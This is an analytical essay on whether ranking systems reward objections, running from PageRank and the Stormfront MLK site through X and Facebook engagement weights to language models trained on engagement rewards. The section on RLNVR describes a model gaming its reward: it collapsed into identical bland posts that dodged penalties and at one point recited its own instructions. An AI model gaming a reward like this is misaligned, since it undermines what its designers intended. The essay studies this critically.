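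PR(A) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)].

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A. PR(T₁) is the PageRank of the first, and C(T₁) is the number of links going out of it. Dividing PR(T₁) by C(T₁) splits that page's credit equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, reduces the credit that passes along links. Every page also gets a small amount, (1 − *d*), even if nobody links to it. Each page's score depends on the scores of others, so a computer starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

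With the formula as printed, the average score is about 1. (Brin and Page describe the scores as probabilities that add up to 1, which would require dividing the first term by the number of pages.) Suppose a university library's page has a score of 6 and three outgoing links. Each link passes on 0.85 × 6/3, or 1.7 points. If the librarian recommends two of the linked pages and calls the third dangerous nonsense, all three still get 1.7 points, because the formula doesn't include the reason for a link.

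Weighting links by the standing of the page they come from can make this worse. A hobbyist's page with a score of 0.5 and fifty links passes on only 0.0085 points per link, so 200 recommendations from such pages would match one warning from the library. Respected institutions issue many of the warnings, so their objections may give a dubious page more credit than its admirers' praise does.

The weighting is useful for other purposes. In *Promise and Pitfalls of Extending Google's PageRank Algorithm to Citation Networks*, Maslov and Redner described how they and their colleagues applied PageRank to the citations among 353,268 physics articles. It picked out important papers that a plain count had missed, such as one from 1929 that ranked 1,853rd by citations and ninth by PageRank. But they warned that every citation measure so far had captured popularity, which may differ from intellectual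 value. Judging citations in other ways would have required information about their context that was not available.

Brin and Page justified the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, occasionally gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank reflects how often the surfer visits it. This is a reasonable model of attention, because people do click on links to pages they have just read are terrible. The problem arises when a search engine uses the result as a measure of quality, just as a university may treat a paper's influence as proof that it is good. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) points out that PageRank is based on the assumption that a link expresses confidence, and that it has no explicit penalty for bad pages.

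That assumption was safer in the older research behind PageRank. Rieder (2012), in *What is in PageRank?*, traces the method back to the 1930s, when the psychotherapist Jacob Moreno gave groups of people questionnaires asking, for example, whom they liked best or admired most. In 1953 Leo Katz proposed a measure of status based on both who had chosen a person and how many had. Every choice is favorable when the question is whom you admire, but people who add links to a web page haven't been asked such a question.

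Rieder argues that using these measures for real rankings depends on the "innocence of the link", the idea that people link for pure enough reasons. On that view, the main threat is deceitful linkers, such as someone who builds a network of fake sites that all point to a client's page. But a librarian who links to a bad page as a warning is honest, so searching for deceit will not catch that link.

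Hostile links can also be deliberate. In a link bomb, many people link to a victim's page using the same phrase, often an insult, so that the search engine shows the page to anyone who searches for that phrase. According to *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011), these links raise the victim's PageRank for every search, and every additional direct link from an attacker strengthens the attack.

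Search engines let people link to a page without giving it credit by adding a tag called "nofollow" to the link. *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) explains Google's version with a page that has three ordinary links and two nofollow links. Each ordinary link passes on a fifth of the page's credit instead of a third, and the remaining two-fifths go to nobody. In the model's terms, the tag gives a condemning link a weight of 0 rather than a negative weight. It works only if the person making the link knows about it.

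### The libraries and the hate site

In January 2018, a Google search for "Martin Luther King" returned, sometimes as high as fourth, a site called MartinLutherKing.org that described King as a communist and a "sexual deviant." The Daily Beast's *MartinLutherKing.Org is Owned by Neo-Nazis* reported that the white supremacist organization Stormfront ran the site, and that it seemed designed to attract children looking for help with school assignments. Librarians had long used the site to teach students how to recognize an unreliable source, and linked to it in their teaching materials.

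Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, had said a month earlier that libraries and other authoritative places linked to the site, often to warn people about sites of this kind, and that "they inadvertently pass on authority to the site." This is good evidence that links that condemn a site inflate its score in a working search engine as well as in the published formula, because Google runs the search engine and had little to gain by saying so.

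This is weaker evidence that those links put the site on the first page. Sullivan called them "one issue," and the site's address also exactly matched what people were searching for. Not all the links from respectable sites were warnings, either. In the discussion under *Unlink hate*, a post asking librarians to remove their links or add the nofollow tag, one participant described contacting seven site owners who seemed to have linked to the site by accident. All seven added the tag. They had apparently mistaken the site for a genuine tribute to King, so even a formula that perfectly distinguished praise from criticism would have counted their links as praise. Some other sites linked to it because they agreed with it.

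Jill Walker Rettberg, who also wrote to site owners asking them to remove their links, complained that Google's algorithm treated linking as condoning. A few librarians replied to *Unlink hate* that removing links amounted to censorship. Its author answered that a library could still discuss the site without adding to its ranking. Stormfront was a case of passive inflation. Nobody in the dispute thought it had provoked the warnings to climb the rankings, and it disguised its views on its home page, whereas a provocateur would have advertised them.

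### DecorMyEyes

Vitaly Borker, who ran an online eyewear shop called DecorMyEyes, said by contrast that he provoked people on purpose. In July 2010 a customer named Clarabelle Rodriguez searched Google for a French brand of eyeglasses and found his shop at the top of the unpaid results. Her order came to $361.97, according to the *New York Times* story by David Segal that *A Bully By Any Other Name* (2011) quotes. She said the glasses were counterfeit, as Segal's interviewer recounted in WNYC Studios' *The Gaming of Google*, and the dispute soon escalated.

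Two years earlier, Borker had posted under a false name on Get Satisfaction, a site where customers were complaining about the shop. Language Log's *"Utterly noxious retail" as Search Engine Optimization* (2010) reproduces the passage, in which Borker told them that their replies brought more visits and sales, and added, "My goal is NEGATIVE advertisement." When Segal asked about it, Borker gave the same explanation: "I've exploited this opportunity because it works," as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google search update punishes bad businesses* (2010).

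Google responded five days after the story came out with *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010), in which senior engineer Amit Singhal wrote that the shop "wasn't really ranking because of links from customer complaint websites." Many such sites, including Get Satisfaction, used nofollow tags. Some of the shop's most reputable links came from mainstream news sites such as the *New York Times* and Bloomberg.

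Google had an obvious interest in denying that its rankings rewarded abuse, but an outside search marketing specialist reached much the same conclusion. For Search Engine Land's *No, You Can’t Rank Well Just By Cultivating Terrible Reviews*, he or she used a Yahoo tool to check links to the shop. Three of the five complaint sites mentioned the shop without linking to it, and Get Satisfaction's links had the nofollow tag. The shop had more than 14,000 links in all, but only one complaint site had links that might have helped. The *Times* link was in a football blog and led to a page selling Versace sunglasses. Many of the other links came from automatically generated spam pages or looked as though the shop had paid for them.

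Bad behavior may still have contributed a little. The Bloomberg article was about someone suing the company behind the shop, so a lawsuit had brought the shop a link from a respected news site. Singhal noted that the article used neutral language, so software that looked for angry words would have missed it. He added that if negative remarks counted against a page, people might be unable to find information about many elected officials. Google instead wrote an algorithm to detect merchants that in its opinion gave customers an extremely poor experience, and said it had caught DecorMyEyes and hundreds of others. It did not disclose how the algorithm worked.

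Language Log raised a different doubt. On November 28, three days before Google announced its fix, a search for the same brand of eyeglasses did not show the shop in the first five pages of results. Bing and Yahoo, which had no connection with Google's fix, didn't show it either. The complaints may have helped the shop years earlier but no longer did when the story appeared, or slightly different searches might still have found it.

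On this evidence, the complaints raised the shop's score very little, and there is no good reason to think they explained its place in the results. Borker may have believed otherwise. In the old post he said that his traffic had never been as high as it had been since the first complaint. But traffic and complaints will both rise at a growing shop that cheats its customers, whether or not one causes the other. Some visitors may also have come directly from the complaint sites out of curiosity.

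Prosecutors later said that Borker encouraged customers to complain online to boost his ranking, according to Fox News. DecorMyEyes is therefore an example of attempted gaming, but it's weak evidence that the ranking led him to mistreat people, because selling counterfeit glasses and frightening customers out of asking for refunds is profitable in itself. Fox Business' *Eyewear website operator sentenced to 2 more years in prison* reports that Borker served a four-year sentence for harassing customers and then received another two years for violating the terms of his release. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Recidivist Defendant Charged In Connection With Fraudulent Eyewear Website* records that prosecutors afterward charged him a third time, over another eyewear site. He evidently had reasons to keep cheating people besides any reward for complaints. A better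 test of whether the ranking encouraged abuse would be whether the hundreds of other merchants that Google demoted began to treat their customers better, but Google did not name them.

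## Social feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Borker's customers could help his shop's search ranking only by linking to it, and few did. On a social feed, an angry reader can help a post just by replying. The neighborhood message board sorted posts by the responses they had already received, while the large networks predict how each reader will respond to each post. Prediction changes the effect of a single objection, but objections can still help a post.

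### How a feed ranker works

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have made parts of its recommendation code public, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In the description that X (2026) released with the code, the "For You" feed comes together roughly like this:

1. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the reader follows and some from strangers. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything by an author the reader has blocked.
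2. A model looks at what the reader has liked, replied to and shared in the past, and estimates the probability that the reader will take each of fifteen actions on each post. The actions include liking, replying, quoting the post with a comment, lingering on it, pressing "not interested" and reporting it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight for that action and adds up the results.
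4. It lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear again and again, sorts the posts by score, and shows the top ones.

The formula has a single term for replies, with a positive weight, so a reader who will probably reply "this is a lie" adds as much to a post's score as one who will probably reply "thank you." The term for quotes has the same fault, since people often quote a post to mock it.

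Suppose two posts about tap water compete for a place in one reader's feed. The calm post gives the test results, and the hostile post says only a fool would drink the water. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights that X published in August 2026. The table uses three of them with made-up probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Calm post: chance | Calm post: points | Hostile post: chance | Hostile post: points |
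|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.023 | | 0.074 |

The hostile post scores much higher, even though the reader is half as likely to like it and four times as likely to press "not interested." It would rank lower only if the chance of "not interested" rose above about 0.32 percent, roughly a tenth of the chance of a reply. Whether hostility raises a post's ranking therefore depends on how many annoyed readers reply to argue and how many press "not interested."

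A hostile reply to a post becomes part of the model's training data. It raises the predicted chance of a reply mainly for people who behave like the person who wrote it, rather than adding a fixed number of points to the post. Someone who argues a lot will tend to see more posts to argue with, while someone who never replies may not see those posts at all. A citation count, by contrast, is the same for everyone who looks it up.

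### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook used to have a more obvious version of this problem. Starting in 2017, its ranking algorithm treated each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. A post with 1,000 likes and 200 angry faces would thus get as many points from likes and reactions as a post with 2,000 likes.

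Some of those angry faces were objections to the posts. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they didn't like. They did not know that this would push more such content. But people can also use the angry face on a news story because the events anger them, without objecting to the story itself. The reaction didn't distinguish between these two kinds of anger, and Facebook promoted posts that received either.

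One Facebook employee warned that giving the angry emoji extra weight could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content," according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2018 the company cut the emoji's weight to four times that of a like. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts drawing angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives more of the internal wording, which included anti-vaccine content.

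Facebook considered a proposal in 2019 to reduce the weight of the emoji reactions, but dropped it at the last moment. A staff member quoted by The Hill said the company had chosen caution by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types." Facebook could have used the reactions to tell anger from affection, but chose to keep treating the two alike. In 2020 it reduced the weight of every emoji to one and a half likes, and it eventually reduced the weight of the angry face to zero.

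Two critics thought the press had overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that a headline about anger was misleading because the fivefold weight applied to every new emoji. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry," the least used of the set. Both are right about the overall effect, since the weighting must have helped far more loved posts than hated ones. But a ranking depends on differences between posts, and a post that infuriated many people still got five points for each angry reaction.

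According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, graphic violence and other disturbing posts became less common in people's feeds after the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. This is better evidence than the formula alone that the ranking had been spreading such posts. It comes close to a test of selection, but the cut removed the weight from anger in sympathy with a post as well as anger at it, and the press accounts don't give the sizes of the effects.

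Facebook's second defense worked badly. The company could halve the score of a post that its software flagged as bad, but scores had no upper limit. A few reached a billion, according to Nieman Lab, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

### X's published weights

Twitter first published its ranking formula in March 2023, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an accompanying file. In his reading, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a New York University center that studies social media and politics. The weights soon changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that Twitter had already updated the file once, and PostEverywhere, a company that sells social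 media tools, gives the weight of a reply in April as 13.5.

The newest version dates from early December 2026. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of the AI model Claude, went through it on the site in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The December figures below therefore rest on one person's reading.

| Action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
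| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 if the two people follow each other |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | no separate term | no figure given |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 formula favored quarrels more than the August 2026 one did. A reply carried 27 times the weight of a like in April 2023 and ten times in August 2026. The 2023 formula gave its largest bonus for replies that the post's author would respond to, including critical ones. In 2023, a rise of about 0.18 percentage points in the chance of negative feedback canceled a one-point rise in the chance of a reply. In August 2026, a rise of about 0.12 points was enough. The comparison is rough because X had replaced the model that produces the probabilities and had split negative feedback into several actions.

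These weights multiply predicted probabilities. After the August release, many people divided 234, the weight of a report, by 0.5, the weight of a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day to explain how the weights work. On average, a reader is over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so the weight has to be large for reports to matter at all. On those figures, reports take away less than half of what likes add. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes the same point about the weights of all the rare actions. Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 to about 79 between August and December. Its weight grew from 43.2 to 55.72, but the weight of a like grew faster.

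The December code has a new rule for posts that provoke people on purpose. X's software labels posts that push people to reply, and according to X's description of the label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick thought the rule was probably in force but could not confirm it, because the last switch is not in the public code. If it works, it removes the reward for asking for replies. But someone who posts an outrageous falsehood doesn't need to ask, and it is unclear whether the label would catch that. X has also written a rule, not yet switched on, that would cut a stranger's post by 70 percent if it had more than seven reposts per hundred likes. The term for this in the code is "negativity," apparently because X takes a shortage of likes as a sign that people are sharing the post in disapproval.

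Under the published formulas, hostile replies inflate a post's score, because replies add to the score and nothing in the formula separates out the hostile ones. The formulas alone don't establish how much hostile replies matter, because that depends on how often the model expects them and on what else is competing for the same place in the feed.

### What rises in the feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets, mixed together in random order.

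The biggest difference was in anger, which was 0.47 standard deviations higher in tweets chosen by the ranking than in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The standard deviations measure how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. The chosen tweets also showed more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. As a check, the language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets, with similar results.

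People liked the tweets the ranking chose slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18 standard deviations).

Not all of this anger is objection. A tweet attacking Republicans may rank highly because Democrats support it, in which case the ranking counts support correctly. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarization, describes a finding that moral and emotional language helped political messages spread more within ideological networks than between them. This suggests that people shared these messages more to show support than to argue with them.

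A result from Milli and colleagues helps separate the two. From the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, they built a third feed of the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Twitter's ranking had evidently been showing people a good deal of material they objected to, as well as hostile material they enjoyed. Selecting tweets by stated preference removed only the first kind, much as ranking by net votes lowers the poisoning claim but leaves the imaginary refund at the top. The pool of tweets was small, though, and half of it came from Twitter's ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

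Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each person's two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that agreed with them, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). People were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with than with content they found palatable. One would expect this pattern if the ranking treats objection as a sign of interest.

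Part of the effect may have another explanation. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reported that the effect was greater for Democrats. X's ranking also favors conservative posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, against 5.4 percent in their chronological ones. If X promotes these posts for some reason other than Democrats' replies, Democrats will still see more that they disagree with. Alternatively, their angry replies may be why the posts rise, which would produce the same feed.

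The same data allow a rough check on whether replies drive the selection. Posts averaged 722 comments and 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed, compared with 145 comments and 2,781 likes in the chronological feed. Both counts were about five times higher, so the ratio rose only slightly, from 5.2 comments per hundred likes to 5.5. Gauthier and colleagues collected these posts in the summer of 2023, a few months after Twitter published a formula that weighted replies far above likes. If the ranking had mainly been finding posts that people argue with, we would expect the ratio to rise more. This is only a hint, because a few enormously popular posts dominate such averages and nobody sorted the comments into friendly and hostile. It suggests that the ranking mostly finds popular posts, with a smaller preference for disputed ones.

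Milli and colleagues' audit found that the ranking chose angrier tweets than the chronological feed, which already reflects whom each person chose to follow. This comparison accounts for much of the possibility that people seek out angry posts on their own. Milli and colleagues mention a similar question about YouTube, where researchers once blamed recommendations for leading viewers to extreme channels, and later found that many viewers arrived through subscriptions and links from elsewhere. People might also have wanted angrier tweets from the accounts they followed than the chronological feed happened to contain, but when asked, they said the opposite about political tweets.

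What people want may have little to do with what they engage with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to emphasize. The resulting order of posts had no correlation with the order in the engagement feed. If engagement had mostly measured disagreement, we might expect the two orders to be negatively correlated.

There is good evidence from people's actual feeds that engagement ranking favors angry posts. The evidence that it also favors posts the reader disagrees with is newer, and fairly good for X. The studies compare whole rankings, so it is still unknown how much of either effect comes from counting hostile replies. To test this, X would have to rank some feeds without counting those replies.

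### Outrage and accuracy

Angry posts can be accurate, and the audits of Twitter and X did not check whether they were. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) compared misinformation with trustworthy news, using data from Facebook and Twitter and two experiments. Misinformation drew more outrage, and outrage encouraged people to share it at least as strongly as it encouraged them to share trustworthy news. People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first if it provoked outrage.

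Outrage therefore helps true stories as well as false ones. False stories gain more because they provoke more outrage. This is to be expected, since their writers can invent whatever will upset people most, while accurate reporters are limited to what happened.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found that health misinformation used more emotional arguments than factual information did. It also cites a project that followed more than 125,000 true and false news stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The false stories spread farther and faster, and they provoked more surprise, fear and disgust. The statement adds that patterns of spread vary by platform. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that people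 who were more exposed to falsehoods from politicians and other elites also used more toxic and outraged language, although this is only a correlation.

Most of this evidence concerns sharing, and people share a false story largely because they believe it or enjoy it. Their anger is often aimed at the people accused in the story. A false post with a huge audience may get most of its shares from believers, unlike Wakefield's vaccine paper, which got most of its citations from critics. Removing the reward for objections would do little to reduce believers' shares. The link between outrage and falsehood is well supported, but debunkers who help spread what they debunk explain only part of it.

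Facebook's finding about angry reactions is the closest thing here to direct evidence that objections promote falsehoods, because some people used the angry face as a dislike button. But a reader who believed an invented story about a vaccine would also have been angry, so an angry reaction was not always an objection.

### Effects on readers

The best-known counter-evidence comes from experiments on how feeds affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their attitudes and level of polarization did not detectably change.

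Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

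The experiment may explain the null result at Meta. People who got the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had found there, so turning off an algorithm may have little measurable effect. But that can't explain why turning the algorithm on left affective polarization unchanged. Seven weeks may be too short to alter how someone feels about a political party, or the angry posts may have had no lasting effect.

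An experiment that moved only hostile posts did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used an AI classifier to identify eight kinds of post expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. A browser extension moved those posts up or down in people's X feeds as they scrolled. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt colder.

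The results are compatible. Swapping one whole feed for another changes many things, including how much entertainment and news people see, and these changes may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only exposure to hostile posts, and by more than a platform's own ranking might. Their result shows that hostile posts can affect people's feelings, while the larger experiments suggest that the actual rankings don't affect these feelings much over several weeks.

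The null results don't count against the claim that objections raise a post's rank. A feed can fill with posts that annoy people without changing which party they dislike, particularly if they already disliked it. But the null results do weaken the argument that engagement ranking must be doing great political harm, which people often assume follows from the evidence about what the feeds contain.

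### What people learn to post

People who post for a living ought to notice if provocation raises their scores. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) followed Twitter users over time and found that those who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Their experiments with simulated feedback supported the view that the feedback helped cause the change.

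People can also pick up the habit by watching others. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that agreed with the participant's side. Participants came to overestimate how normal such posts were, and this was associated with a greater intention to write them. Intentions are weaker evidence than actual posts, and participants in a simulated network have no real audience to please or offend.

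Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would have missed part of the ranking's effect if Twitter users had already learned to write angrier tweets. The tweets in their chronological feed came from people who had spent years on a site that rewarded engagement, so those tweets may have been angrier than they would have been without the ranking.

In both sets of experiments, people learned mostly from their own side's approval, which is what likes and most shares express. This supports the idea that engagement teaches people to be outraged, but it is little evidence that they learn to attract outraged replies from opponents, as Borker boasted of doing with customers. A better test would follow the same publishers before and after Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, to see whether those that had depended on them most became milder.

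People study the ranking formulas. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that the 2023 code release might help people game the ranking, and by 2026 Mick was turning each new set of weights into advice for posters. In December the advice was to stop soliciting replies, because X might no longer count them.

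## Language models rewarded for public reaction

Since 2025, several research teams have used replies, votes, citations and the choices of simulated shoppers as rewards for training language models. These experiments are the most direct test of whether rewarding public reaction teaches provocation, because the researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can compare the model before and after training.

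### Engagement on Bluesky

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) built the reward that most resembles a citation count. They used posts that shared news articles on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and gave each post nine points per repost, four per reply and one per like. This signal is unsigned, so an angry reply adds as much as an approving one. A post with 5 likes and 30 angry replies scores 125, while a post with 60 likes, 6 reposts and no replies scores 114.

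They adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of the same person's last five posts with links. This corrects for the size of a person's following. It also takes some credit away from people who often start quarrels, because those quarrels raise their averages. But someone who usually posts calmly gets nearly full credit for a single post that starts a fight.

The model was very small, with half a billion parameters, and no live audience saw its posts. It wrote posts about news articles, and a program compared the meaning of each one with that of old Bluesky posts. Each old post's similarity to the new one was multiplied by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest result was the reward. A new post with a similarity of 0.8 to the most successful old post would earn 0.8, while an exact copy of a middling one might earn 0.5. This reward favors provocation only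 if provocative posts did well on Bluesky and the program detects their tone as well as their subject.

Krishnan and Evans warn that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write "sensationalized, controversial, or 'clickbait' content." They say their first reward, which used engagement alone, led to gaming and clickbait, but they give no examples or counts of the clickbait. The gaming they describe in detail involved repetitive text rather than controversy. Their training algorithm has the model write eight posts about an article and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. After about 100 steps, all eight were the same bland headline and link. This avoided the penalties Krishnan and Evans had added for bad writing, and because no post was above average, the algorithm had nothing left to reinforce. In later runs the model repeated phrases, and at one point it began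 reciting its own instructions.

The proposed safeguards against sensationalism are to score posts for quality and safety as well as engagement, and to have people review the output. The penalties tried so far were for faults such as copying the prompt, repeating phrases and writing almost nothing, and an inflammatory lie could avoid them all. Scoring for quality and safety, expert evaluation and a study of resistance to gaming are all listed as future work, so the safeguards that matter most here remain untested.

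The results come from six prompts. A rating of "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5 after training, but Krishnan and Evans describe the improvements as qualitative observations. They did not measure accuracy or hostility, or publish the posts to see how people responded. The samples they print are gushing rather than hostile. One post about a company that stopped shipping to the United States says "In a shocking turn of events," and another calls Chongqing "a true marvel of urban planning." Because the model is so small and the prompts so few, the lack of provocative samples is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

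### Popular posts as training data

Engagement can also affect a model through its training data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four language models extra training on Twitter posts. One batch contained posts under 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The control batch contained posts over 100 tokens long with no likes, retweets, replies or quotes. A post that 600 people had mocked in replies would count as popular, because the total doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval.

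After training on the short, popular posts, Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 57 percent of the questions on a science reasoning test correctly, compared with 72 percent after training on the control posts. It often answered without reasoning first. It was also more likely to follow harmful instructions, and it scored 76 out of 100 for psychopathy on a personality test, compared with 40 for the control. But the original model had scored 2, so training on the control posts also raised the score, by about half as much. Nor did the score rise steadily with the share of popular posts, since training on an even mixture produced a score of only 29.

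Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 17 points and length alone by 10. Length had the larger effect on safety. The score for following harmful instructions was 29 points higher after training on short posts than on long ones, but only 6 points higher after training on popular posts than on ignored ones. They did not separate the two effects for the personality test.

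Popular tweets therefore seem to be poor training material even when they are not selected by length. We can't tell from the experiment whether objections contributed to this result, since nobody separated the posts that people admired from those they argued with. The models were also trained to imitate the posts and received no reward for attracting replies.

### Votes on Reddit

A Reddit comment's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, so disapproval lowers it. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. They labeled a comment as rewarding if its karma was at least 40 percent of the karma of the comment above it, and as non-rewarding otherwise.

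This rule makes large and small communities comparable, but it makes it hard for corrections of popular false comments to count as rewarding. If a false comment has 1,000 points, a correction underneath it needs 400. A correction with 350 points gets the same label as a reply that everyone disliked. The rule also gives odd results for negative scores, since taken literally it would label a reply with −15 points as rewarding if the comment above it had −50.

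The finished reward model classified new comments correctly 71 percent of the time. Scott and Roberts used it to train six language models under two conditions. The models practiced on ordinary chat prompts in the Benign condition and on Reddit conversations in the Toxic condition. Scott and Roberts predicted that the Benign models would have fewer harmful side effects, because they would learn from Reddit's votes without being exposed to its arguments.

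The table gives their results for toxicity, where lower is better, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Toxicity before | Benign | Toxic | TruthfulQA before | Benign | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
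| LLaMA 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

The prediction was fairly accurate for toxicity. Benign training lowered it in five of the six models, and Toxic training raised it in three. But the two smallest Pythia models became less toxic after training on Reddit than after training on ordinary chat. Benign training also lowered every model's overall score on a bias test, which measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to their opposites. It did not reduce racial bias, and Scott and Roberts attribute this to the reward model itself.

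Sycophancy fell slightly in five of the six Benign models, too few for statistical significance. In both Falcon models it fell much further under Toxic training than under Benign, the opposite of what the prediction implies. For Falcon 1B, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.38 under Benign training and to 0.18 under Toxic.

The prediction failed on truthfulness. All six Benign models got worse, and five ended up worse than the Toxic version of the same model. Scott and Roberts state that factuality fell in every condition, but the Toxic versions of all three Pythia models improved. The two smaller ones finished with nearly identical scores, which is odd because one is about fourteen times the size of the other. Both may have settled into similar stock replies, in which case their improvement would be weak evidence that they became more truthful.

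Scott and Roberts conclude that karma inherently conflicts with accuracy. The Benign results support this, since those models never trained on Reddit conversations. They also lost at most one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so they apparently hadn't just forgotten what they knew. But no comparison group was trained the same way with an unrelated reward, and nobody checked whether high-karma comments were less accurate. Training for karma lowered the Benign models' truthfulness scores, but it isn't clear that votes for false comments were the reason.

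In a further experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the name of each comment's community and the time of posting, which improved its predictions of karma by three or four percent. When they used it to train Falcon 1B, however, the toxicity score was 0.100, worse than before any training, and sycophancy also rose. Pythia 1B did not show these problems. Better prediction of public reaction therefore made a worse reward for at least one model. Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model had learned shortcuts that work only on Reddit.

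### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models compete for customers, voters and social media users, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote a post meant to get as many likes as possible while "staying faithful to the facts." Each of twenty simulated users then saw two posts and chose which to like. El and Zou trained the model on the posts most users preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the users thought of each post.

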